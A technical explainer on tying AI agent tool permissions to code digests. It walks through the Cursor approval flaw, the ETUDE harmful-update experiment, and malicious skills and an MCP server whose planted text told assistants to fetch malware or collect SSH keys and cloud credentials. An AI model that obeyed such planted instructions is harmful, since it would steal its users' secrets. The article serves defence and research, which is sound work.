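# Binding AI tool permissions to the digests of code and models

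## Permissions, digests and provenance in AI tool use

An AI agent is a language model and a program that lets it act through tools, which are functions that read files, run commands, query databases or call web services. Before a tool runs, the agent program usually checks whether the user has permitted it. Agent programs commonly store that permission under the tool's name, so it stays in force when somebody replaces the tool's code. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that permissions could remain in force after such a change.

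The alternative is to bind the permission to a digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes from a sequence of bytes. The agent program records the digest of the code the user approved, computes the digest again before the tool runs, and refuses to run the tool if the two differ. The same check works on an AI model's files.

### How a tool call works

Many agent programs reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for which Kan and colleagues count over 177,000 community-contributed tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a division of work between a host, the application the user runs, and servers, programs that offer tools. A server can be a process on the user's machine or a remote service. The host enforces consent, handles authorization, and creates a separate client to talk to each server.

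Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather tool as its standard example. If the tool's server is local, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches it as a subprocess and the two exchange one-line messages over the subprocess's standard input and output. When the client asks which tools exist, the server replies with the tool's name (`get_weather`), a one-sentence description and a schema for the arguments. The host passes these to the model, which receives no other information about the tool before using it.

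Now the user asks about the weather in New York. The model cannot run anything itself, so it emits a tool name with concrete arguments, here `get_weather` with the location set to New York. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls this a tool proposal. The agent program, or harness, receives the proposal, and a component of the harness called the gate decides whether to carry it out. The gate may ask the user or find a grant, which is a stored record of an earlier permission. According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol, hosts must obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

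If the gate lets the proposal through, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request. The request consists of the tool's name, the arguments, and some required metadata about the protocol version and the client. No required field identifies the code that will run. The server runs whatever function it currently has under that name and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy), which the harness appends to the model's context.

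The model receives the tool's reply to its request but no record of the execution in between. A local server is an ordinary process, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it. One of the page's examples is a malicious startup command that sends the user's private SSH key to an outside website. Other secrets may be easier to reach, since local servers read their credentials from environment variables, according to a glossary by the software vendor Zuplo. A weather tool that also copied a key file could return the same temperature as one that didn't, so neither the model nor a filter that searches its input for malicious instructions would detect the copying. A confirmation prompt does not help much because, as Kan and colleagues observe, the user who clicks "allow" authorizes the call without verifying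 the code that will carry it out.

### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Computer security has two classic ways of recording who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call them list-oriented and ticket-oriented. In a list-oriented system each protected object has an access control list, which names the users or programs that may use it. In a ticket-oriented system each user or program holds unforgeable tickets, one for every object that it may use. Such a ticket is a capability. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, a textbook chapter, describes a capability as doing two jobs at once: it identifies an object, and it carries the rights to perform stated operations on that object. (MCP documents also use "capability" for any feature that a client or server supports, which has nothing to do with the security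 term.)

A stored entry such as "always allow `search`" grants access by name, but the name may not identify a single tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a `search` tool, and server names may not be unique either. Even when a name identifies one tool, it does not determine the tool's code, which is the problem digest binding addresses.

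A program can also apply its own authority to a name that someone else supplied. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a license to write in its system directory because it kept a statistics file there. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing data was lost.

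Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own license and the user who invoked it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. He calls such a program a confused deputy. In a capability system, the user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had none to pass.

An agent program is in much the same position. Bouras and colleagues write that the harness has the user's privileges while the model picks the names on which those privileges act, possibly under the influence of a hostile sentence in a file it has just read. Their remedy, CapScope, is a harness that keeps a set of capabilities for each agent outside the model's context. A capability is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test on the arguments, such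 as whether a path lies under `src/`. The harness allows a proposal only if the agent holds a capability with the right effect type whose test the arguments pass.

The experiment used five Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of places, for a total of 300 runs. Under the three more conventional permission schemes, the planted action took place in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. Under CapScope it took place in 3 of 75, and the agent completed about as many repairs (68 of 75, against 68 to 72 under the other schemes). This is a small experiment on one coding agent, but it is decent evidence that a check outside the model can stop actions that planted instructions lead the model to attempt.

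CapScope does not address what happens inside a permitted command. Bouras and colleagues give the example of `pytest`, a program for running tests that imports code from the project, so an agent with permission to run `pytest` also runs whatever code it imports. Hardy mentions this problem, the Trojan horse, as the companion to the confused deputy. It arises because whoever runs a program yields authority to it. A tool whose publisher has swapped in malicious code is a Trojan horse, and a capability that limits only the calls does not detect the swap. To detect it, the gate needs some way to identify the code.

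MCP's security guidance describes a related problem, called the confused deputy, in the login procedure for remote services. An intermediary server uses one fixed client ID for everybody. Once a user consents, the login service remembers the consent under that ID, so an attacker who registers a new client with the intermediary can use the old consent without a new prompt. The guidance prescribes storing consent for each specific client. A permission stored under a tool's name has the same fault, because the record is less specific than what the user agreed to.

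### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Two further principles come from the same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder; Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the relevant page for a computer security course. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. The weather tool, for example, needs access to one weather service but not to the user's home directory.

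Fail-safe defaults means that a system should refuse access unless some rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, and somebody soon complains, while a faulty mechanism for excluding bad requests tends to let them in, which nobody may notice in normal use. The gate should therefore fail closed, refusing to run a tool if it finds no digest on record, cannot compute the current one, or finds that the two differ.

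A third relevant principle on the page, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A standing approval, meant to last for many runs without a new prompt, is such a remembered result. It can still be sound, provided that something invalidates it when the facts it was based on change.

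### What a digest shows

SHA-256 takes an input of any length and returns a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and anybody can repeat the computation because it involves no secret. The digest of `abc` begins with `ba7816bf`. Changing one letter or adding a space at the end gives an unrelated digest.

How far a user can trust a matching digest depends on who might be trying to produce a false match. Suppose a user has approved a file *x*. An outsider who wants to substitute another file must find some *x′* with the same digest as *x*, which takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts for an ideal 256-bit function. The tool's publisher has an easier task because it writes both versions. It can search for any harmless file and any harmful file that share a digest, submit the harmless one for approval, and replace it with the harmful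 one later. Finding such a pair, called a collision, takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. That is still infeasible for SHA-256, but researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a permission should not rely on either.

With a sound hash function, a matching digest is very strong evidence that the bytes are the same. It is not evidence of who made them, since anybody can compute a digest of anything, or of what they do when they run. Kan and colleagues likewise conclude that an integrity check can show that an update changed a tool's files, but not whether the update is malicious. Correcting a typo in a comment changes the digest as thoroughly as adding a back door does.

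Some systems use the digest as the address of the data, which is called content addressing. The version control system Git finds stored objects this way, and container registries, which distribute packaged software, let users request an image by digest. The recipient can compute the digest of whatever arrives and discard the data if the digest does not match, so a dishonest server can withhold the data but cannot substitute something else unnoticed. Requesting data by name or version tag does not allow this check. The table compares these references with signatures and provenance, the two usual kinds of evidence about origin.

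| Reference or evidence | What it identifies | Who can change what lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, e.g. `get_weather` | Whatever tool the server now offers under that name | The server's operator, or anyone who can write to the installed files |
| Version tag, e.g. `1.4` or `latest` | The release to which the publisher attached the label | Whoever controls the label, unless the registry forbids moving it |
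| Digest | One exact sequence of bytes | Nobody, as long as the hash function holds |
| Signature | The key that signed the bytes | The holder of the key, or a thief, who can sign different bytes |
| Provenance | The source, builder and publisher of an artifact, as far as the evidence is sound | Those who control the source or the build, who can produce a new artifact with an equally good record |

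The rows cover identity, integrity and origin. Names and tags identify the tool somebody means, a digest shows whether the bytes are still the ones on record, and signatures and provenance show where the tool came from. A tool can pass one check and fail another. If a user approves an impostor's package by mistake, it will pass every later digest check because its bytes never change. A new release from the genuine publisher will have a valid signature but a digest that doesn't match the one on record. A permission tied to the publisher's key would let that release run at once, but one tied to the digest would not.

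Good provenance does not establish how code will behave either. In the XZ Utils case, which Kan and colleagues cite, a real maintainer of a Linux compression library spent about two years earning trust before adding a back door.

### The rule

A digest-bound permission combines three older ideas: capabilities, content addressing and fail-safe defaults. The grant states which operations it allows on which resources, as a capability does. It refers to the code by digest and not by name. Where the grant or the match is missing, the answer is no. The resulting rule is short:

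**Run the tool only if the grant covers the requested operation and the current digest of the code equals the approved one.**

In symbols, let *t* be the tool and *a* the arguments that the model proposes, *g* the grant, *d* the digest recorded in it, *x* the code that is about to run, and *H* the hash function. The gate allows the run only if

covers(*g*, *t*, *a*) and *H*(*x*) = *d*.

A grant of this kind is not quite a capability in Hardy's sense, because the gate looks up a record instead of receiving an unforgeable token. Bouras and colleagues likewise describe CapScope as a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every request must pass, and not as a true capability system. Without an unforgeable token, security depends on protecting the record. A local tool often runs with the user's own privileges, so if the grants are stored in a file that the user can edit, the tool may be able to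 edit it too.

Both conditions are needed. Suppose a grant lets the weather tool look up forecasts for cities in the United States. If the model asks for Paris, the first condition fails, even though the code is approved. If the model asks for New York after the publisher has replaced the code, the grant covers the request but the second condition fails. But if the tool was already copying key files when the user approved it, a request for New York meets both conditions, and the tool runs.

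## How an approved tool changes without a new approval

In August 2025 the security company Check Point described a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server once, then accepted any later change to the command that started the server. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### The Cursor flaw

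A software project can include a configuration file that lists its MCP servers, and a team that shares the project's repository shares this file too. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's machine, and the command's arguments. According to Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, Cursor tied the user's approval to the entry's name alone. An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

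1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, which only prints text.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees Cursor's approval prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the entry's name.
4. The colleague synchronizes the repository or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without a prompt.

The new command then ran every time the colleague opened the project. In their demonstration, Charikov and colleagues used it to take remote control of the machine. The attacker needed no prior access to that machine. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes an advisory in which Cursor says an attacker could change the trusted file in a shared repository or edit it on the victim's computer. Anyone with permission to commit to the project could use the first method.

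Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the vulnerability, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt.

The corrected version ties the approval to the exact text of the entry, which has the same effect as storing a digest of that text. But the approval may not cover the program that the entry runs. Suppose the entry's command is `node weather.js`. Somebody who edits `weather.js` changes what will run without changing the entry. What runs can also change without an attacker, for example when a package of a fixed version loads newer dependencies. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) reports a similar limit in Codex CLI and Claude Code, whose standing approvals match the text of a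 command and are not tied to the contents of any file.

### Rug pulls and other routes to harm

Security researchers call such a switch a rug pull. Somebody offers a harmless tool, waits until people trust it, and then changes it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, uses the term for any change in a server's behavior after an initial audit. Kan and colleagues use it more narrowly, for updates that change the text a model reads. The tactic is older than AI agents. Kan and colleagues cite the event-stream incident, in which an attacker became the maintainer of a popular JavaScript package and then added code that stole cryptocurrency.

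Kan and colleagues classify attacks through tools by when the harm is introduced and how it takes effect. The harm may be present when the agent program admits the tool, or an update may add it later. It may take effect through the tool's code, or through text, such as a tool description, that leads the model to make a harmful call. The table shows what a digest check can do in each of the four cases.

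| When the harm arrives | The tool's code does the harm | Text leads the model to do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| At admission | Cannot stop it: the digest on record is that of the harmful code | Cannot stop it: the digest on record is that of the harmful text |
| In a later update | Can stop it, if the digest covers the changed code | Can stop a changed description, if the digest covers descriptions, but not harmful text that the tool fetches while it runs |

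A digest check blocks an update only until somebody approves the new version. If a user approves a harmful version without examining it, that version goes on record and the gate will let it run from then on. The check also requires access to the code, which the user of a remote server does not have.

An update can add harmful code to a tool without changing its name, description or argument schema. The attacker then does not have to persuade the model of anything, only wait for it to call the tool for its ordinary purpose.

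### The ETUDE experiment

Kan and colleagues built an attack of this kind, called ETUDE, and tried it on seven agent programs: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the main experiment, each program first admitted a harmless tool that tidies text in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The researchers then loaded an updated version, and the user asked the agent to clean a text. The updated tool cleaned it properly but also carried out one operation that nobody had requested.

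The tool performed one of three such operations: sending a file of made-up credentials to an outside recipient, placing an order through a web service, or overwriting a research note. The researchers controlled the recipient, the service and the note, which were all test versions. Kan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if there was evidence from outside the agent: a received copy that matched the credential file, an order in the service's records, or the specified new text in the note. They counted the user's task as complete if the agent's final reply contained the whole cleaned text.

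The researchers combined each of seven programs with each of three harmful operations, giving 21 conditions. They ran five rounds of 20 tasks in each condition, or 2,100 tasks across all conditions, and used GLM-5.3-Flash throughout. For comparison, they ran the other three kinds of attack in the same 21 conditions. They also added a review of each tool's code before its first use, but did not repeat it when the tool changed. The table gives the averages.

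| Attack | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code, added by an update (ETUDE) | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Harmful description, added by an update | 20.2% | 96.4% |
| Harmful description, present at admission | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Harmful code, present at admission | 0% | 0% |

Kan and colleagues give ETUDE's success rate as 100.0% in their text, but their detailed results show two failures in 2,100 tasks. The agent failed to deliver the correct text in eight tasks. A user who judged the tool by its results would have seen almost no sign that anything was wrong.

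The attacks at admission failed because the review withheld the tool in all 105 rounds with harmful code and in 95 of the 105 rounds with a harmful description. Task completion was low because the agent could not use a withheld tool.

Harmful descriptions added by an update got past the review, but they worked only if the model made an additional call. How often it did so varied greatly between agent programs, even though all of them used the same model. It made the call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but never in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that each program's prompts and way of organizing the work may affect whether the model treats the added instructions as part of the normal procedure.

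The strict scoring also lowers the 20.2% figure. In the research-note conditions, the changed description led the model to overwrite the note in 42.4% of tasks, but the model wrote the specified text in only 14.4%. The user loses the original note whichever text replaces it. If every unauthorized overwrite counted as a success, the average for this attack would rise to 29.5%, still far below ETUDE's rate.

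The researchers then repeated the credential test with other models. They tested the seven programs with four model settings (GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its thinking mode on and off). ETUDE succeeded in 96.4% of tasks on average and in at least 80% for every combination of program and model setting, while the harmful description's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The choice of model therefore matters much less when the attacker only needs the model to call a tool correctly than when the attacker has to persuade it.

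ETUDE also worked with a tool that computes statistics from tables and one that generates calendar files, in all 36 tested combinations of program, tool and harmful operation. Some attempts failed, most often with the statistics tool. In the research-note conditions, Kan and colleagues traced these failures to 33 calls in which the model passed badly formatted data. The tool stopped before computing the statistics or running the harmful operation, so these failures do not show that any program or model refused the attack.

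The paper's abstract gives different overall figures of 97.6% for attack success and 95.9% for task completion. Kan and colleagues do not show the calculation, but an equal-weight average over 42 conditions reproduces both numbers. These are the 21 main conditions plus 21 more in which the seven programs ran the credential test with the three other model settings. In the additional conditions, attack success averages 95.2% and completion 92.4%, which lowers the overall figures. The completion figure also uses a stricter standard, which requires the agent to call the right tool the right number of times with the right input. The paper reports a lead of 85.1 percentage points over the strongest competing attack, which also comes from the 42 conditions. In the main experiment, the lead is 79.8 points.

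The researchers wrote the tools for the experiment themselves rather than modifying tools that people use. Their test program also switched in the updates, by restarting or reloading each tool through the agent program's own mechanism, and approved individual calls when an agent program required it. The success rate therefore applies to cases in which a harmful update is already in place and the model calls the tool. Nearly complete success should be expected in those cases, since a program that runs will normally do what its author wrote. The rate does not measure how often real tools receive harmful updates or how quickly users install them.

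The researchers also added the review before first use, which is not a standard feature of the seven programs. Without it, harmful code would probably have run as reliably at admission as after an update. An attacker gains from waiting only if someone examines new tools, or if the tool attracts users while it is still harmless.

The experiment does show that all seven programs ran the new code under the old permission. Kan and colleagues conclude that authorization must bind to the specific implementation that somebody examined. They tested file similarity, code review and runtime auditing as defenses, but not an exact digest check. The argument for a digest check is instead that adding an operation to a tool changes its digest.

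### Cloned skills on skills.sh

A campaign in July 2026 used the same tactic outside the laboratory. It involved skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign through skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel.

On 2 July the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organization whose names resembled those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire repository. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the genuine ones, had appeared on skills.sh, where one showed 2,264 installs. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but did not change the skills.

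The attacker made the skills themselves malicious on 11 July by placing a new setup document in seven locations. The document contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it as part of the normal installation. The program searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-manager tokens and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. On the same day, the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list.

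Zenity Labs noticed the campaign on 1 August, when the counters for the whole family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of receiving the report. The registry counts installs, not unique users, and the total adds up several skills that refer to one another, so one user may be counted many times. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were.

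The campaign was only partly a case of an approved tool that changed. The counters were still small around 11 July, so most installs probably came after the change. Those users admitted a skill that was already malicious, and a digest check does not help in that case. It could have protected only the people who installed a clean copy in the first days and later received the update, provided the digest covered the whole skill and not just its main file. The main files described legitimate tasks, while the command that fetched the malicious program was in the setup document, which agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip.

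Even an exact digest of the skill would not have covered the downloaded program. The program was on the attacker's server, where the attacker could replace it at any time without changing any file in the skill.

The early clean period still helped the attacker, because the registry attached installs and trending positions to the skill's name. The malicious version kept the harmless version's reputation, much as changed code keeps a permission stored under a tool's name. The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. Other researchers identified one within two hours and the other within one hour, while the skills stayed up for about three weeks after they turned malicious.

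Removing the skills from the registry did not delete them from users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who already had the skills have to delete their copies by hand. It also reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

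### The SANDWORM_MODE worm

An attacker can also add a new tool and leave every approved one unchanged. The SANDWORM_MODE worm did this in February 2026. Hive Pro reports that the security company Socket disclosed it on 20 February. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Socket found it in at least 19 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

Many of the packages had names that imitated well-known ones. For example, `suport-color` behaved like `supports-color` but also ran the worm when a program imported the package. The worm stole credentials and used them to publish more infected packages and modify GitHub repositories. It waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines before starting the stage that spread it further, but started that stage immediately on automated build servers.

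The worm also installed a malicious MCP server and added it to the configurations of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code Continue and Windsurf. The server supplied text instructing the AI assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens without drawing attention to it. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026), a separate analysis for the security company Endor Labs, confirms the malicious server.

Under Kan and colleagues' classification, the malicious server was harmful at admission and worked through text that the model reads. Comparing the digests of approved tools would not have detected it, because those tools had not changed. A gate that fails closed would still have refused the new server because it had no grant.

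This works only if the worm cannot write a grant for itself, and it was already editing the assistants' configuration files.

### Integrity checks in MCP

Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that MCP does not require cryptographic server identity or content integrity, and that trust depends on a server's web address or local path. Their description still appears to hold after the specification was revised on 28 July. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a digest or signature for tools, or a new approval when a tool changes.

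Some of the new features deal with changes to tools, but for other purposes. A client can subscribe to notifications that a server's list of tools has changed. The server sends these notifications, so an attacker who controls it can withhold them. Even an honest server may have no reason to send one if only a tool's code has changed, since the list contains names, descriptions and schemas. Servers must also state how long a client may keep a copy of the list, which helps the client avoid stale information but does not show whether somebody has tampered with the tools.

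The revision further recommends that servers return their tools in a fixed order, so that clients can store the list more efficiently. A fixed order would also make it easier to bind an approval to the list, because reordering the tools would change the digest even if every description stayed the same.

The specification is stricter about login credentials. A client must store its credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them, must not use them with another server, and must register again when the authorization server changes. The list of changes has no equivalent rule for tool approvals.

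The official MCP Registry, where developers announce their servers, uses digests for one package format, MCPB, which packs a server into a single file. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry stores only metadata, and its entries refer to packages stored elsewhere. An entry for an MCPB file must include the file's SHA-256 digest. The registry does not verify the digest, but according to Model Context Protocol, clients do so before they install the file.

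Servers can also be packaged as container images. The registry requires each image to contain a label that matches the server's name in the catalogue. Model Context Protocol describes this check as part of verification, but the check only links the image to a catalogue entry. It does not fix the image's contents, so a publisher can put the same label on an entirely different program.

The MCPB digest protects against a file being damaged or replaced between the publisher and the user. It does not protect against the publisher, who supplies both the file and its digest and can issue a harmful release with a matching digest. The documented check also does not cover changes that another program may make to the files after installation. To detect those changes, a client would have to store the digest alongside the user's permission and compare it again before each run.

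## How a permission is bound to a digest and checked

The record that holds both the permission and the approved digest is a digest-bound grant. A useful one has six fields.

| Field | Content | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The agent, user or session that may use the grant | Any other agent on the machine could use it |
| Artifact digest | The SHA-256 digest of the approved code | Replacement code would inherit the permission |
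| Operations | What the holder may ask the tool to do | Approval of one function would cover all the others |
| Resource limits | The files, accounts or network hosts involved | A tool approved for one calendar could open them all |
| Expiry | The time after which the gate ignores the grant | A forgotten approval would last indefinitely |
| Issuer's signature | A signature over all the other fields by whoever approved the tool | Anyone who can edit the record could widen it |

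The signature protects a grant against a tool that can edit the file storing it, because any change to the grant makes the signature invalid. This protection works only if the tool cannot use the signing key, so the key belongs under a separate account or in dedicated hardware. The signature doesn't stop somebody from restoring a grant that the user has since replaced, because the old grant's signature is still valid. An expiry date limits how long the old grant can be reused, and a list of revoked grants can block it sooner.

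The check itself is short:

```
may_run(request, grant, artifact):
    if there is no grant:                              refuse
    if the issuer's signature does not verify:         refuse
    if the current time is past grant.expiry:          refuse
    if request.caller is not grant.holder:             refuse
    if request.operation is not in grant.operations:   refuse
    if request.arguments go beyond grant.limits:       refuse
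    if SHA256(artifact) differs from grant.digest:     refuse
    run the artifact, confined to grant.limits
```

The gate fails closed, so it also refuses if an error occurs at any line. The signature test comes early because the gate cannot rely on the other fields until that test passes. The digest test comes last because the gate has to read the whole artifact, which usually makes this test the slowest.

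The gate must find the artifact through its own configuration. If the request could specify which file to hash, a manipulated model could point to the approved file while the harness ran a different one.

Resource limits appear twice in the pseudocode. The gate can check limits on the arguments before the code runs, but only the operating system or a sandbox can enforce limits on what the code does while running, such as which hosts it contacts.

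### A calendar tool before and after a one-byte change

Suppose a user approves a tool that reads a work calendar and needs to contact one server. The digests in this example are illustrative.

```
holder:      the user's calendar assistant
digest:      sha256:9f2c41d7...e06b
operations:  read_events
limits:      calendar "work"; host api.calendar.example
expiry:      31 December 2026
signature:   made with the user's key
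```

The user asks what is on for Thursday, and the model proposes `read_events` for the work calendar. The gate verifies the grant's signature and confirms that the date, caller, operation and arguments fit the grant. It then reads the tool's file and computes its digest, `9f2c41d7...e06b`. This matches the one in the grant, so the tool starts, with network access to `api.calendar.example` only.

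Later, an attacker who can write to the installed files changes one letter in the code, so the address becomes `api.calendor.example`, which the attacker controls. The tool would now send the user's calendar login there. The model proposes the same call, and every test passes except the last, which fails because the file's digest is now `b70318ea...52fd`. The gate therefore refuses to run the tool.

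The limit on network hosts would also have stopped this change, if the operating system enforced it. But an attacker could instead rewrite `read_events` to delete events through the permitted host. The operations field would not prevent this, because it only restricts which operations the model may request, and the request would still name `read_events`. Only the digest ties that name to the code the user approved.

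Web browsers already make a similar comparison. Content Security Policy is a web standard that lets a site's operator restrict which scripts browsers run on its pages. The operator can list the SHA-256 digests of permitted scripts in a header that the server sends with the page. The browser hashes each script embedded in the page and runs only those whose digests are on the list. If an attacker inserts a script through a comment form, the browser doesn't run it because its digest isn't on the list.

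The browser's rule is simpler than a grant because it attaches no operations or resource limits to the digest. A permitted script can do whatever the page otherwise allows. The site's operator supplies both the script and the list, so the rule protects the site against outsiders but doesn't protect visitors from the operator. For an agent's tool, the recorded digest has to come from the person who approved the tool or someone acting for them.

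### One digest for all of an agent's tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) binds a permission to everything an agent can use instead of to a single tool. In its example, an agent with a certificate for generating code and running unit tests then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary identity certificate remains valid because it identifies the agent's key but not its tools.

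Zhou's remedy is a capability-bound certificate, where "capability" means the model and tools at an agent's disposal and not an unforgeable token. It extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use. Besides the agent's identity, public key and validity dates, it records the model's provider, name and version, limits on delegation, and a list of tools that Zhou calls the skills manifest. Each tool *i* has an entry with four parts: an identifier *sid*, a version *ver*, a hash *h* of its code and a set of permissions *P*. The issuer hashes the whole list:

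*H*_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(*sid*ᵢ, *ver*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)}))

The function "canonical" puts the list into a standard form, so that the same tools always give the same hash. When the agent later asks for access at time *t*, the same calculation over its current tools gives *H*(*t*), and the rule permits access only if

*H*(*t*) = *H*_cert.

If somebody replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version, *h* changes and so does the hash of the list. Adding a tool or widening a tool's permissions also changes the hash of the list. New messages and memories don't change it, because they are not in the manifest. For closed-source tools, *h* is only a hash of the public description.

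A single hash covering all of an agent's tools makes the decision all or nothing. If an agent has twenty tools and the publisher of one corrects a typo, the agent loses everything that depends on the certificate until somebody issues a new one. Separate grants would suspend only the tool that changed. The advantage of a single hash is that the issuer approves the tools as a combination. This can matter when two tools are harmless separately but could leak data together, such as one that reads private files and one that sends email.

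Zhou's verification algorithm has four phases, and a failure in any of them denies access:

1. The chain of certificates must start from a trusted root, and every signature must verify. An agent that delegates to another agent may not pass on more than it has. The new certificate may not permit a higher access tier, additional models or a higher call rate, and it must permit strictly fewer further delegations.
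2. The hash of the current manifest must equal the certified one.
3. The access tier of the requested credential must be within the certificate's limit.
4. The certificate must not be on the revocation list.

The algorithm determines whether an agent may use a credential, such as the key to an online service. It does not check a proposed operation against the permissions *P* in the manifest, so a gate for individual tool calls would need to add that check. A complete implementation would also have to check the validity dates, which none of the four phases does.

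Zhou measured verification in the basic version at 97 microseconds on an Apple M2 computer. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds in an enhanced version, which lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing the full list of tools. This may be useful when the agent and the service belong to different companies. Both times are small compared with the 50 to 500 milliseconds that Zhou gives for a typical MCP call.

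However, neither figure covers the complete check. The 97 microseconds cover the signatures on the certificates, and the 13.8 milliseconds cover the privacy-preserving proof. Zhou separately reports 5.1 microseconds for hashing a manifest of ten tools, which is so short that the manifest must already have contained the hashes of the tools' code. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 100-megabyte tool takes a tenth of a second, about a thousand times as long as the basic verification. A gate that hashes large tools before every call would therefore spend most of its time reading files.

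### Who computes the current digest

The equality rule is only useful if *H*(*t*) describes the tools the agent actually has. In Zhou's basic version, a verifier receives the list of tools and hashes it. In the enhanced version, the agent computes the hash and sends a proof that it matches the certificate. An attacker who controls the agent can defeat either version by submitting the approved list while the agent runs something else. In the enhanced version, the proof would still be valid because it covers only the submitted hash, not the running code.

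In Zhou's threat model, an attacker can compromise agents and modify their tools. Zhou proves that a mismatch always leads to denial, but a compromised agent that reports its own tools will never report a mismatch.

The component that measures the tools should therefore be outside the agent's control. Zhou also built a demonstration proxy for MCP calls, which detected an added tool and a replaced implementation in live tests. Such a proxy is well placed to measure the tools if it reads their code itself instead of accepting a list from the agent.

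Personal computers have a long-standing precedent for this arrangement. Many contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can seal a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, to a particular state of the machine. As the computer starts, each piece of startup software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the digest to the chip. The chip combines that digest with the value already in one of its registers:

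new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ digest of the next component)

The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Software can add to such a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If somebody replaces the boot loader, the final value differs from the one recorded when the secret was sealed, so the chip does not release the secret.

Each component measures the next, so a malicious boot loader cannot report a false digest for itself. Nothing measures the first component, so manufacturers try to make it hard to modify. The gate is the equivalent component in an agent program. If an attacker can alter it, a correct digest in the grant offers no protection.

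### Signed definitions and tool certificates

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which the publisher of an MCP tool signs the tool's definition with a private key and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. The definition consists of the tool's name, description, argument and output schemas, version and required permissions. The signature check stops an impostor who copies a well-known tool's name and description but doesn't have the publisher's key.

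The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved. It asks for approval if the tool is new or has a higher version number. If the version number is the same but the definition's hash has changed, the client reports tampering and asks again. An outsider could not have signed the changed definition, so this test mainly catches a publisher who alters a tool without changing its version number. If the version is older than the approved one, the client logs a warning and leaves the decision to a local policy. That policy needs care because an attacker may want to bring back an old version with a known flaw. An exact digest check would refuse the old version automatically.

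Bhatt and colleagues allow a publisher to include a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests that its server accepts. The hash can reveal a change in the interface, but it does not cover the code, which can change while the interface stays the same.

In one of their own examples, a wallpaper tool gains the user's trust, and then its publisher changes the server's code to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The name and version stay the same. If the rest of the definition does too, the signature still verifies and the hash still matches. A separate limit on the tool's file access might block the theft, but the definition check would not detect the change. The harmful updates in the ETUDE experiment would pass this check for the same reason.

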